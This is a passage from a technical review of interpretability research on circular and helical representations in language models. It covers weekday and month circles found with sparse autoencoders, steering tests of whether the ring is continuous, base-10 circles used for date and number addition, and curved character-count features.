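where each *fᵢ* is now a short list of numbers and *Vᵢ* is a matrix that places it in its own subspace, such as a plane for a circle. Any two of these subspaces are almost at right angles, meaning that the inner product of a unit vector from one with a unit vector from the other is at most some small δ in size. The features must also be irreducible, and independent of one another on inputs where they are active together.

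A space may hold fewer features if each has more dimensions. In a space of *d* dimensions, one can choose about *e*^(*Cdδ*²) single directions that are at right angles to within a tolerance *δ*, for some constant *C*. For features with up to *k* dimensions, Engels and colleagues prove only that at least (1/*k*)*e*^(*Cdδ*²/*k*²) fit, so allowing two dimensions cuts the exponent to a quarter. They take this as a reason for models to use multi-dimensional features only where necessary. However, their upper bound is far higher, and the calculation assumes that every feature uses all *k* dimensions.

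The revision keeps the idea that features can be added together. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates two claims that had both been called "linear". The first is that each feature has a single direction. The second is that features combine by addition and become stronger by scaling, and he considers this one much more important. A circle conflicts only with the first claim, because it can lie in its own subspace and be added to other features, and each point on it can move outward from zero as the feature gets stronger.

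### Searching a dictionary for circles

An SAE's dictionary contains single directions, so a circle can only appear in it as a group of dictionary features. If just two features span the plane of the circle, both must be active at almost every point. If many features share the plane, neighboring ones point in similar directions. Engels and colleagues therefore looked for groups of features that are often active together or have similar decoder vectors. In practice, they found the interesting groups using the similarity between decoder vectors.

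They first tried the idea on artificial data made up of points in ten dimensions, each taken from one of two circles in planes at right angles to each other. They trained an SAE with 64 dictionary features on these points and split the features into two clusters by the angles between their decoder vectors. The clusters matched the two planes, and rebuilding the data from one cluster at a time recovered the two circles almost exactly.

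The procedure is the same for a language model. After clustering the decoder vectors, one runs the SAE on many activations and sets every dictionary feature outside the chosen cluster to zero. This leaves only the part of each activation that the cluster accounts for. One then drops the inputs on which no feature in the cluster is active and plots the rest using PCA. This isolates a feature that PCA on the full activations could miss.

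For GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the researchers used an existing SAE for layer 7 and divided its roughly 25,000 dictionary features into 1,000 clusters. For Mistral 7B, an open model, they trained their own SAEs on over a billion tokens. The layer 8 SAE had 65,536 dictionary features, too many for the same clustering method. They instead linked each feature to the two with the most similar decoder vectors, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This produced about 2,700 clusters.

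GPT-2 had circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. The circle was usually clearest in the second and third principal components. The first component reflected how strongly the cluster was active, and the radius of the circle grew with it, so the full shape was closer to a cone. This is the outward scaling that Olah describes. Mistral also had circles for days and months. Tokens about the weekend fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between December and January.

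The order of the days around the circle is the important finding, because day names appear in similar sentences and closeness alone would be unsurprising. If every pair of days were equally similar, the seven vectors would form a regular simplex, and no plane would favour one order over another. On an evenly spaced circle of radius 1, the inner product is 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart, so the circle contains information about which days are neighbours.

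Jake Mendel made the same point in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, arguing that a list of features and when each is active leaves out something important if it treats their positions as arbitrary. *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* has since found all the days in the correct order again, using another kind of learned dictionary.

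### Do researchers find circles because they look for them?

Engels and colleagues inspected about 500 of the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by hand and reported three circles (0.6%). Of about 2,000 Mistral clusters, only those for days and months looked clearly interesting (0.1%). Most clusters had no obvious structure, but Michaud picked out a dozen of the GPT-2 clusters as possibly interesting, including numbers ordered by value, amounts of money, "up" against "down", and Republicans against Democrats.

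Researchers chose these examples by looking at two-dimensional plots, and they had reason to expect circles. Earlier studies had found circles in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, which is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. Apollo Research's post calls this a streetlight effect, meaning that people search where it is easiest to look. A shape that needs four or five dimensions could easily look like a formless cloud in every two-dimensional plot.

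This worry only slightly weakens the evidence for the circles themselves. Someone who looks through many plots may find a vague ring that seems meaningful, but is unlikely to find all twelve months in calendar order by chance. Seven days can go around a ring in 360 different orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, and twelve months can do so in almost 20 million. If someone made 10,000 plots with the months in random order, the probability that at least one would show the calendar order is about 1 in 2,000.

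The worry matters more for how common such structure is. Mendel thought it made circles more likely to be the rule than the exception, because they are the shapes researchers were best prepared to see. Engels and colleagues found few examples, which neither refutes nor supports this view. They suggest that they may have failed to interpret some clusters, that most multi-dimensional features may need more than two dimensions, that the clustering may be too weak, or that there may not be many examples to find.

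The two scores make the search less dependent on human judgement. Engels and colleagues measured *S* and *M* for every GPT-2 cluster on pairs of neighbouring principal components, averaged the results, and ranked the clusters by *S*(1 − *M*). Days came 9th out of 1,000, years 15th and months 28th. When they combined the scores differently, days rose to 8th and years to 12th, but months fell to 105th. People had already chosen these three clusters by eye, and all three ranked high. Other clusters with less clear meanings scored higher, so a high score only marks a candidate for inspection.

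Other searches show how much the results depend on the clustering method. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream* describes a search that reduced the dimension of the decoder vectors with UMAP before clustering them. It found a group of features for single years but none for weekdays or months, although a direct search of the largest dictionary found ten weekday features. In Mistral, the weekday cluster appears only at intermediate similarity thresholds, because lower thresholds merge almost everything into one cluster and higher ones separate the days.

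A more automatic search did no better. *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* scored GPT-2 clusters for holes in the cloud of points, using up to 20 principal components, so that nobody had to spot a ring in a flat plot. It found no cluster that was clearly about days or months, so the researcher could not test the score on the known circle. He suspected that his sample of a million tokens was too small. He also blamed his use of an existing SAE, but Engels and colleagues had used an existing one for GPT-2 too. Goodfire's later *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* groups features by when they are active instead of by the similarity of their decoder vectors.

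### Changing the day inside a model

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". With seven starting days and durations of one to seven days, there are 49 weekday questions. The months give 144. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month had the highest score among the possible answers:

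| Model | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 did about as well as random guessing, which would get about 7 weekday questions and 12 month questions right, so it cannot do the task even though it has both circles. A circle in the activations therefore does not guarantee that a model can do calendar arithmetic. Llama and Mistral did well enough to make an intervention worthwhile. Oddly, both did very badly when the same problems were written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

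The intervention changes the activation at the token for the starting day or month. For a given layer, Engels and colleagues took the first five principal components of these activations across all the questions. They then fitted a linear map from those five numbers to two, so that day number *k* would land as close as possible to

circle(*k*) = (cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7)).

For months, 12 replaces 7. To change Monday to Thursday, they put Thursday's ideal point on the circle into the activation and set everything else to its average over all the questions:

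*x′* = *x̄* + *WᵀP⁺*(circle(*k′*) − *PWx̄*)

Here *x̄* is the average activation, *W* extracts the five principal components, *P* is the fitted map, *P⁺* is its pseudoinverse (which converts a point on the circle back into five numbers), and *k′* is the number of the new day. Unlike ordinary patching, this method uses nothing from a run on the new day. The only information about the day in the changed activation is its position in one plane.

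Three interventions served as comparisons: replacing the whole activation at that token with the one from a question about the new day or month, replacing only the five principal components, and replacing the whole activation with the average. Each weekday question was paired with the six other starting days and each month question with the eleven other months, giving 294 and 1,584 interventions per layer and method. The measure was the model's score (logit) for the old answer minus its score for the new one, so a negative value means that the new answer now scores higher.

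In the early layers of both models, changing the position on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, and usually better than copying the five principal components. The comparison with copying is not quite fair, because copying the components leaves the old day in the rest of the activation, while the circle intervention erases it. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token of the question.

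The fitted map is limited as evidence because it was fitted to arrange the days in a circle. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the plane they had found by clustering Mistral's dictionary, without using any questions about dates. The activations from the weekday questions formed a circle in that plane too. At layer 8, the average difference in scores was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the plane fitted to the questions. The new answer was typically about 7 times as likely as the old one, compared with 13 times for the fitted plane.

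The plane from the dictionary also transferred better to other layers. When they applied both layer 8 planes at layer 6, the fitted one had almost no effect (0.03), while the one from the dictionary gave −2.32. They suggested that the SAE may have found something closer to the model's real feature. The transfer is also the best evidence that the circle in the plots is the same as the one in the interventions.

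In a further experiment, the researchers moved the activation at layer 5 of Mistral to points that no real day occupies. They tried 100 angles and radii from 0 to 2, recorded which answer had the highest score, and concluded that the day is encoded in the angle. But seven separate directions, one for each day, could produce much the same result. If a later layer selects the day whose direction has the largest inner product with the activation, doubling the radius doubles all seven inner products and doesn't change which day is selected.

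### What the model does with the day

The interventions show that the plane contains enough information about the starting day to determine the answer, and that the model uses that information. It is less clear that the circular arrangement matters, although a conference poster by Engels and colleagues sums up the interventions with "Yes, the circle is causal!" None of the comparisons used a circle with the days in the wrong order, and the interventions would also work on a model that had memorised all 49 combinations of day and duration.

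A circle would be useful for the calculation because addition becomes rotation. Moving forward two days means turning by two-sevenths of a circle from any starting day, and a network can add the angles *a* and *b* with identities such as

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

Small networks trained on modular addition use a method of this kind, which researchers call the "clock" algorithm. It does not require calendar order. Addition would work just as well if each day were two-sevenths of a circle after the one before, which would make the order around the ring Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. The calendar order of the real circles may therefore come from something other than arithmetic, such as the statistics of text.

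Engels and colleagues also looked for the answer day inside the network. By patching its parts separately, they traced the calculation to the MLPs, the layers that process each token position on its own. Attention layers, which move information between positions, bring the starting day and the duration to the last token, and later MLPs produce the answer there. The first principal components at that point showed no circle for the answer.

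They then used linear regression to predict each activation from the starting day and the duration separately, and subtracted the prediction. The residuals in Mistral's layer 25 formed a clear circle, ordered by the answer day, which the starting day and the duration had obscured. Engels and colleagues say this suggests that the models may use the clock algorithm or a related one called "pizza". But several methods of computing the answer could lead a model to represent it as a circle. The researchers did not intervene on this second circle.

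The models' mistakes are just as ambiguous. In the paper's list of wrong answers, 13 of Mistral's 18 weekday errors are one day too early, and 17 of its 19 month errors are one month too early. A slightly wrong angle would cause errors like these, but so would counting along a list and stopping one step short. In its 20 weekday errors, however, Llama always answered Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, whatever the correct day was, which is hard to explain by a slightly wrong angle.

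In the dictionary plots, the points for the days mostly sit at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. Olah suggested that finding midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday would favour one continuous feature over a collection of separate ones. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral, the early versions moved towards the previous day and the late versions towards the next. These shifts show that context can move a day along the circle, but not that the model uses the positions in between. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) later found that the weekdays behave more like seven discrete states.

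## Whether the weekday circle is continuous and used in calculation

In a suitable plane of language models' activations, the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle. Plots of this arrangement do not show that the circle is continuous, meaning that a point between Monday and Tuesday represents something in between, such as late Monday night or doubt about which of the two days it is. They also do not show that the model calculates by moving around the circle from one day to another. A model that only needed to tell the days apart could store them at seven points on a circle and never use the points in between or the angles.

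### Steering along a fitted curve

The main evidence for continuity comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues' *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token, where the model is about to answer, in layer 28 of 32. They then averaged the activations for all questions with the same correct answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. This circle is therefore for the answer day, while the 2024 interventions mostly concerned the starting day.

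They drew a second curve through the model's outputs. An output here is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words together. The distance between two lists *p* and *q* is

*d*(*p*, *q*) = ‖√*p* − √*q*‖ / √2

which is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The average outputs for the seven answers also form a loop in calendar order, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to the days next to it.

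Wurgaft and colleagues then steered the model from each day to every other day, through 50 points along the curve or 50 points along a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, it tended to jump between days that are not neighbours. They scored each path by how far its outputs were from the curve of normal outputs. The average was 0.34 for curved paths and 0.93 for straight paths, and the results were similar for months (0.36 and 1.09).

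This is good evidence that the curve is a better guide for steering than a straight line, but it is little evidence of continuity between days. The curve passes through the average for every day, so a path along it from Monday to Thursday has to pass through Tuesday and Wednesday, whether or not the points between days mean anything. Only the stretches between neighbouring days test continuity, and there the two paths hardly differ. On an evenly spaced circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre, but the midpoint of a line from Monday to Tuesday is 0.90 from the centre, almost on the circle. Steering along the curve also changed only the first 64 principal components of the activation, while steering in a straight line replaced all of it, which could account for some of the difference in scores.

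Wurgaft and colleagues also claim that distances in activation space match distances in behaviour. For weekdays, distance along the activation curve correlates at 0.99 with distance along the output curve, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distance between activations. But they had only seven averages, so they added four interpolated points, which no run of the model produced, between each pair of days on both curves. Distances along any two loops that pass through the same days in the same order at roughly even intervals will be almost perfectly correlated, whatever the model does between days.

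Their reverse test is somewhat stronger. They chose a series of outputs along the output curve and, starting from a straight line, searched for activations that would produce them. The search moved towards the activation curve, which accounted for 77% of the variation in the resulting paths, compared with 42% for the straight line. So near the output, activations close to the curve are one way to get a mixture of two neighbouring days. The test doesn't show whether any ordinary text puts the model in such a state.

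### What lies between the days

Gupta and colleagues tested the gaps directly by moving the activation around the ring in equal steps and measuring how much the output and the later activations changed. They used the same kind of curve, but fitted it at the weekday token in layer 2. They used ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" because questions about dates might force a choice between seven options. The names of the days have 74% of the total probability at the answer position of those questions, compared with 2% at the end of the ordinary sentences.

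Equal steps had little effect near each day and a large effect between days, so the response looked like a staircase. This difference grew from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 instead changed the output more smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found.

A simple explanation for the smoothness in late layers is that the scores for possible next words depend fairly directly on the activation there. Moving the activation gradually from Monday's average to Tuesday's lowers Monday's score and raises Tuesday's, so the output shifts gradually even if the points in between have no meaning elsewhere in the network. A change at layer 2 has to pass through most of the network, which can pull it towards one day or the other. This comparison is also imperfect, because when Gupta and colleagues repeated it on questions about dates, they steered the starting day at its own token in layer 2 and the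 answer at the last token in layer 28, so both the layer and the token position changed.

They also measured sensitivity, meaning how much a tiny change to the layer 2 activation alters the activation at layer 28. Earlier studies had found that activations from real text tend to be in regions of low sensitivity, with more sensitive regions between them. On and around the ring, the map had seven regions of low sensitivity, one for each day. These extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel, which gave the paper its title. The table shows how many times more sensitive the model was between days than at them:

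| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the days' subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The large numbers are all for movement along the ring, where the model has to switch from one day to the next at some point, and they show that Llama and Mistral switch quickly. The other rows are better evidence on whether the gaps are unnatural for the model, and the differences in those rows are much smaller, or absent in GPT-2 XL. When Gupta and colleagues removed the names of the days from the possible next words, the seven peaks became smaller but did not disappear, so those words explain only part of the effect.

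If the gaps between days on the circle are meaningful, some text should produce activations there. Time of day is the obvious candidate, because Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues tested 22 clock times in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" and found the same shifts, but they were at most 6.30°, while neighbouring days were 44.33° to 59.81° apart. If the circle represented time continuously, late evening would be almost halfway to the next day. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts about as large as those caused by clock times.

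The model represents the time of day in a direction almost at right angles to the weekday plane. To see which direction it uses, Gupta and colleagues steered sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the predicted hour. Moving halfway to the next or previous day on the ring changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). An equally large change along the direction that separates "early" from "late" phrases, with its component along the ring removed, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This is the clearest of their results because the second intervention shows that the method can detect an effect when there is one.

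The other candidate is uncertainty. If the ring were like the triangle of beliefs that Shai and colleagues found in small transformers, uncertainty between Monday and Wednesday would put the activation between those two days. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days. As the preference weakened, activations moved towards the centre along one day's spoke, the line from the centre to that day. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke barely changed. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations were on that day's spoke. The average of all the activations at an even split would be between the spokes, where there are few individual activations.

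For neighbouring days, however, the two groups were too close to separate cleanly, and the gaps between neighbouring days matter most for continuity. The result for days further apart fits what Wurgaft and colleagues observed in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. That model was less certain when questions added larger numbers of days, and each range of numbers had its own ring. Uncertainty changed which ring the activation was on, while the position around the ring still gave the day.

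Finally, Gupta and colleagues tested whether any activations fall between the days. They took nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day and used a third of them to find the weekday plane. In the rest, activations for the same day were widely scattered. Their typical distance from the day's average was 0.65 of the ring's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart, so many points fell between the days. But a point's position also depends on the preceding text. To separate the effect of the text from that of the day, they replaced the final day of each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. This removes any shift that affects all seven days equally, but would preserve a rotation around the ring. The scatter fell to 0.23, and the points formed seven separate clusters.

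So the changes in context mostly move the whole ring without rotating it. This also means the weekdays meet only the graded version of Engels and colleagues' test for an irreducible feature.

Gupta and colleagues note that researchers do not fully understand what causes regions of low sensitivity or whether such regions reliably mark natural activations. The curve between the days is also a guess, so a real continuous path could lie elsewhere and the steering would miss it. These problems affect the tests with time of day and web text less, because those tests use activations from actual text. Days of the week are also a single concept with only seven values, so they may be unusually likely to look discrete.

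A continuous quantity can behave differently from weekdays. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley, where the car passes through every intermediate position. Steering the network's activations along the curve for position produced frames in which the car moved smoothly uphill, while steering them in a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous frames. The evidence against continuity therefore applies to weekdays, and other curves need separate tests.

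### How Llama adds months and days

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then working out that the fourteenth month is February. Another way to answer would be to start at August on a circle of months and turn halfway round to February. With that method, nothing in the model would need to distinguish 2 from 14.

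They first searched for the parts of the activation that hold the starting month, the number of months to add (the offset), and the answer. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a few directions in the activation and patches along them.

Suppose the model is running "two months after April" and the patch comes from "six months after October". If the chosen directions capture only the starting month, the model should answer December, which is two months after October. Training adjusts the directions, but not the model, to make this happen as often as possible. Feucht and colleagues did this separately for months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock, and plain addition such as "6+8=", with up to 8 or 16 directions.

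In all three calendar and clock tasks, interventions at the last token just before the layer 18 MLP could change the starting point and the offset separately, with success rates of 93–99%. After that MLP, the same interventions worked much less well, but the answer itself could now be copied from one question to another (85% for months, 98% for weekdays and 94% for hours). The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs in this MLP, which is also where the sum first became available in plain addition.

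These percentages are limited evidence because training selects directions that produce the desired answer. There are only 98 weekday questions, so the pairs held out for testing mostly recombine questions already used in training. A better test is whether the results transfer between tasks without being trained to. Feucht and colleagues copied the answer part of the activation from "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model tended to answer February. For sums that a month question could produce, this worked about as often as the model answered such questions correctly without intervention.

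They then copied in the other direction, from questions about months into plain addition. When they copied from "six months after August", the model typically answered 14, or sometimes 114, perhaps because calendar sums never need a hundreds digit. It gave one of these two answers in more than 60% of cases and never answered with a month. Questions whose answer was March led to 3 or 15, depending on the sum. This is hard to reconcile with turning around a circle of twelve months, where 3 and 15 would be the same point. When the model got the month wrong, as with "twenty months after October", it had often calculated the correct sum, here 30, but failed to convert it to a month.

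The sum itself has a circular representation, but the circles are not those of the calendar. Feucht and colleagues trained linear readouts on plain addition to recover

sin(2π*n*/*T*) and cos(2π*n*/*T*)

for a sum *n* and many different periods *T*. The clearest periods were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit numbers in base 10 and are related to the helices that other researchers have found for numbers. On the circle with period 10, 14 is at the same point as 4 and 24. On the circle with period 20, it is opposite both of them. The circle with period 2 shows only whether the sum is even. Together, the circles identify the sum.

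The same readouts could change the model's answers about dates. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, so setting the circles to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This generally worked across many questions. But the change had to be scaled up by a factor of ten, and it didn't work on some questions, so these features probably don't control the answer alone.

### The 28 shared neurons

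Feucht and colleagues also identified neurons that carry out the addition. They looked for neurons in the MLP of layer 18 whose output vectors lay largely within the part of the activation that holds the answer to plain addition. There were 28, about 0.2% of the total. Nearly all the neurons they found in the same way for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28. They then set either these neurons or all the others in that MLP to zero:

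| Task | Normal accuracy | 28 neurons set to zero | All others set to zero | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Plain addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The first three rows cover offsets of up to one full cycle. The neurons were chosen for their role in plain addition, so the large drops in those rows are good evidence of a shared mechanism. Accuracy remains well above guessing, though, so some of the calculation happens outside these neurons.

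Each neuron takes two readings of the activation, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two. It then scales its output vector by the product and adds it to the activation. In one neuron with period 5, one reading responds to starting hours that are multiples of five and the other responds to offsets of 1, 6, 11 and so on. The output vectors of neurons with the same period add up to a vector that points to the correct sum on the circle with that period. So Llama uses something like the "clock" method of adding angles, but on circles for base 10 instead of the circle for days or months.

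The weekday results are the least tidy. When Feucht and colleagues copied sums from weekday questions into plain addition, the results were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were number 5. Steering with the circles worked best when they treated Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They say they do not understand how the model numbers the days. Zeroing the neurons shows that weekday questions depend on the addition mechanism, but the exact sequence from day to number and back is much clearer for months.

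They also point out that, with offsets of up to 24, the model answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of those that went past December. A circle has no beginning or end, so rotating past December should be no harder than rotating past any other month.

But this pattern may depend on the test. In the 2024 experiments, the closely related Llama 3 8B missed only one month question, although 78 of the questions go past December. Those questions were worded differently, and Engels and colleagues compared only the scores of the twelve months.

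### What remains of the 2024 claims

Feucht and colleagues repeated Engels and colleagues' search for a circle, using the first five principal components. At the token for the starting day or month, they found a circle throughout the network. At the last token, where the addition happens, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22–25, although the answer was already available after layer 18. They could have missed a faint circle outside those five components, so the patching results are stronger evidence that the addition does not depend on one.

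These findings are compatible with the 2024 interventions. Replacing Monday's position in the plane with Thursday's changed the answer because later layers take the starting day from that position, and they can then convert the day to a number. The layers at which steering works also fit this explanation. When Gupta and colleagues steered a model on questions about dates, changing the starting day at its own token succeeded about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never by layer 22. Changing the answer at the last token had no effect before layer 18 but succeeded 83% of the time by layer 31.

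The evidence therefore still supports the claims that the circle exists and that the model uses the information in its plane. The circle is "causal" only in the sense that the position of the starting day affects the answer. Engels and colleagues' finding that the angle determines the day also holds, but seven separate spokes, one for each day, explain it as well as a continuous ring does. Their evidence that the ring represents times between the days is now weak.

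The suggestion by Engels and colleagues that models add dates with a clock method has narrowed the most. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method appears to run on base-10 circles. Nobody has shown the same for Mistral, the model in which Engels and colleagues found a circle for the answer at layer 25. Feucht and colleagues did not test subtraction or questions about the time between two dates. They also did not work out how the model turns 14 into February, so the circle in the later layers could still have a part in that step.

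## Curved representations of numbers and character counts

The base-10 circles that Llama uses for sums about months are part of how language models represent ordinary numbers. As Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) recount in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Liu and co-workers found in 2022 that small transformers trained on modular addition generalise to new sums when they learn circular representations of the numbers. In 2023, Nanda and co-workers described the "clock" method that these networks use.

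Kantamneni and Tegmark then looked for the same method in three language models trained on general text. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

### The number helix

They first ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and recorded the activations after its first layer. Fourier analysis, which splits a signal into repeating waves, showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers from 0 to 99, the first principal component also rose in a nearly straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two patterns in one formula for the activation of a number *a*:

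*h*(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

The matrix *C*, fitted by linear regression, maps the nine entries into activation space, with one column for each entry. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, shaped like a spring. With four periods, it describes four circles that share one straight axis. The choice of 100 as a period is partly an assumption, made because the slow waves were harder to interpret and 100 suits a base-10 number system.

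To test the helix, they took a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with the formula's value for the right one. They then measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The table compares the helix with other replacements, using the best layer for each:

| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
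| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

Nine principal components keep as much of the variation in the activations as any nine-dimensional linear summary can, yet the helix does better on addition and subtraction, so it must keep more of what the model uses for those tasks. The polynomial is also a smooth curve with nine terms, so its poor result shows that the helix's waves matter. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, and the original helix still gave sensible positions for numbers left out of the fit. The principal components did better than the helix on the last three tasks, so the activations must contain something useful that the helix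 formula doesn't capture.

The circles do almost as well without the straight axis, but the test replaced only numbers below 100. All four periods divide 100, so 7 and 107 are at the same point on every circle and only the axis separates them. The periods Feucht and colleagues found also all divide 100, which might explain why they sometimes got 114 instead of 14 when they copied a sum between questions.

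### Adding 3 and 4 with angles

On the circle with period 10, each step is 36°. The number 3 is at 108° and 4 is at 144°, and the two angles add up to 252°, which is the position of 7. A network that holds only the sines and cosines can get there by multiplying and adding:

cos 252° = cos 108° cos 144° − sin 108° sin 144° = (−0.309)(−0.809) − (0.951)(0.588) = −0.309

sin 252° = sin 108° cos 144° + cos 108° sin 144° = (0.951)(−0.809) + (−0.309)(0.588) = −0.951

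The sum 8 + 9 also ends at 252°, after one extra turn, because 17 has the same last digit as 7. On the circle with period 100, 7 is at 25.2° and 17 is at 61.2°. That circle alone could identify any number below 100, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would change the answer. Circles with shorter periods give the last digit more reliably. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles for this reason, much as people add with decimal digits rather than a slide rule.

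In GPT-J, they traced the calculation through three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14–18 produce a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. About 1% of the model's neurons are enough to answer 80% of the questions. The inputs to these neurons vary periodically with *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

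Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the sines and cosines to perform the addition, so the model might get from the first two helices to the third in another way. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama than in the other two models. Feucht and colleagues came closer to showing the missing step by analyzing 28 Llama neurons, each of which multiplies two readings of the activation.

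### Counting the characters in a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a number that the model has to work out for itself, unlike the numbers in a sum, which are written in the prompt. Some text, such as old emails and court rulings, has lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where a line ends, a model needs the number of characters so far in the current line, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the next word. But it receives only tokens, which are not labelled with their length.

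The main example has a line width of 50 characters. The last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long, and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly predicts a newline there. On prose wrapped to widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model adapted to every width by about the third line.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six principal components account for 95% of their variation. A linear readout also predicts the count very well (*R*² = 0.985). This doesn't show that the averages lie along a straight line, because a spring also rises steadily along its axis, and a readout along that axis would ignore the coils.

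A large learned dictionary contains ten features for the same count. Each is active on one stretch of the curve, such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters, and the stretches get longer as the count rises. At most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths give the position between them.

Removing the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer hurt the model's predictions substantially only where the next token was a newline. In a finer test on the "aluminum" example, the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, changing only the part within the six dimensions. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line. As with the weekday plane, these tests show that the model uses the information in the subspace, but they don't show that the information has to lie on a curve for the model to use it.

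Attention heads compute most of the character count. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and copies information mainly from tokens where the inner product is large. One head in the first layer attends to the last newline for about four tokens, and during that span its output corresponds to a count of 5–20 characters. Once its attention has moved entirely off the newline, its output corresponds to about 40. The head also adjusts its output for whether recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. Each head that contributes to the count moves the activation roughly along a straight line, but the heads respond at different distances from the newline, so the sum of their outputs traces a curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an *R*² of 0.93, and eleven heads across two layers reach 0.97.

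### Why a curve, and why it ripples

If a model gave each of the 150 counts its own dimension, it would use a lot of space, and an estimate off by one character would be as far from the right one as an estimate off by 100.

A single straight line has the opposite problem, because if neighbouring counts must be some minimum distance apart, the vector for 150 has to be about 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale their activations at each layer, which removes much of the difference in length. An attention head compares vectors by their inner product, which on a line is the product of the two numbers. A count of 42 would give 2,100 with a width of 50 and 4,200 with a width of 100, so the largest width would always score highest, even when another width matched the count better. On a circle, the inner product depends on the angle between two points and is largest where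 they match.

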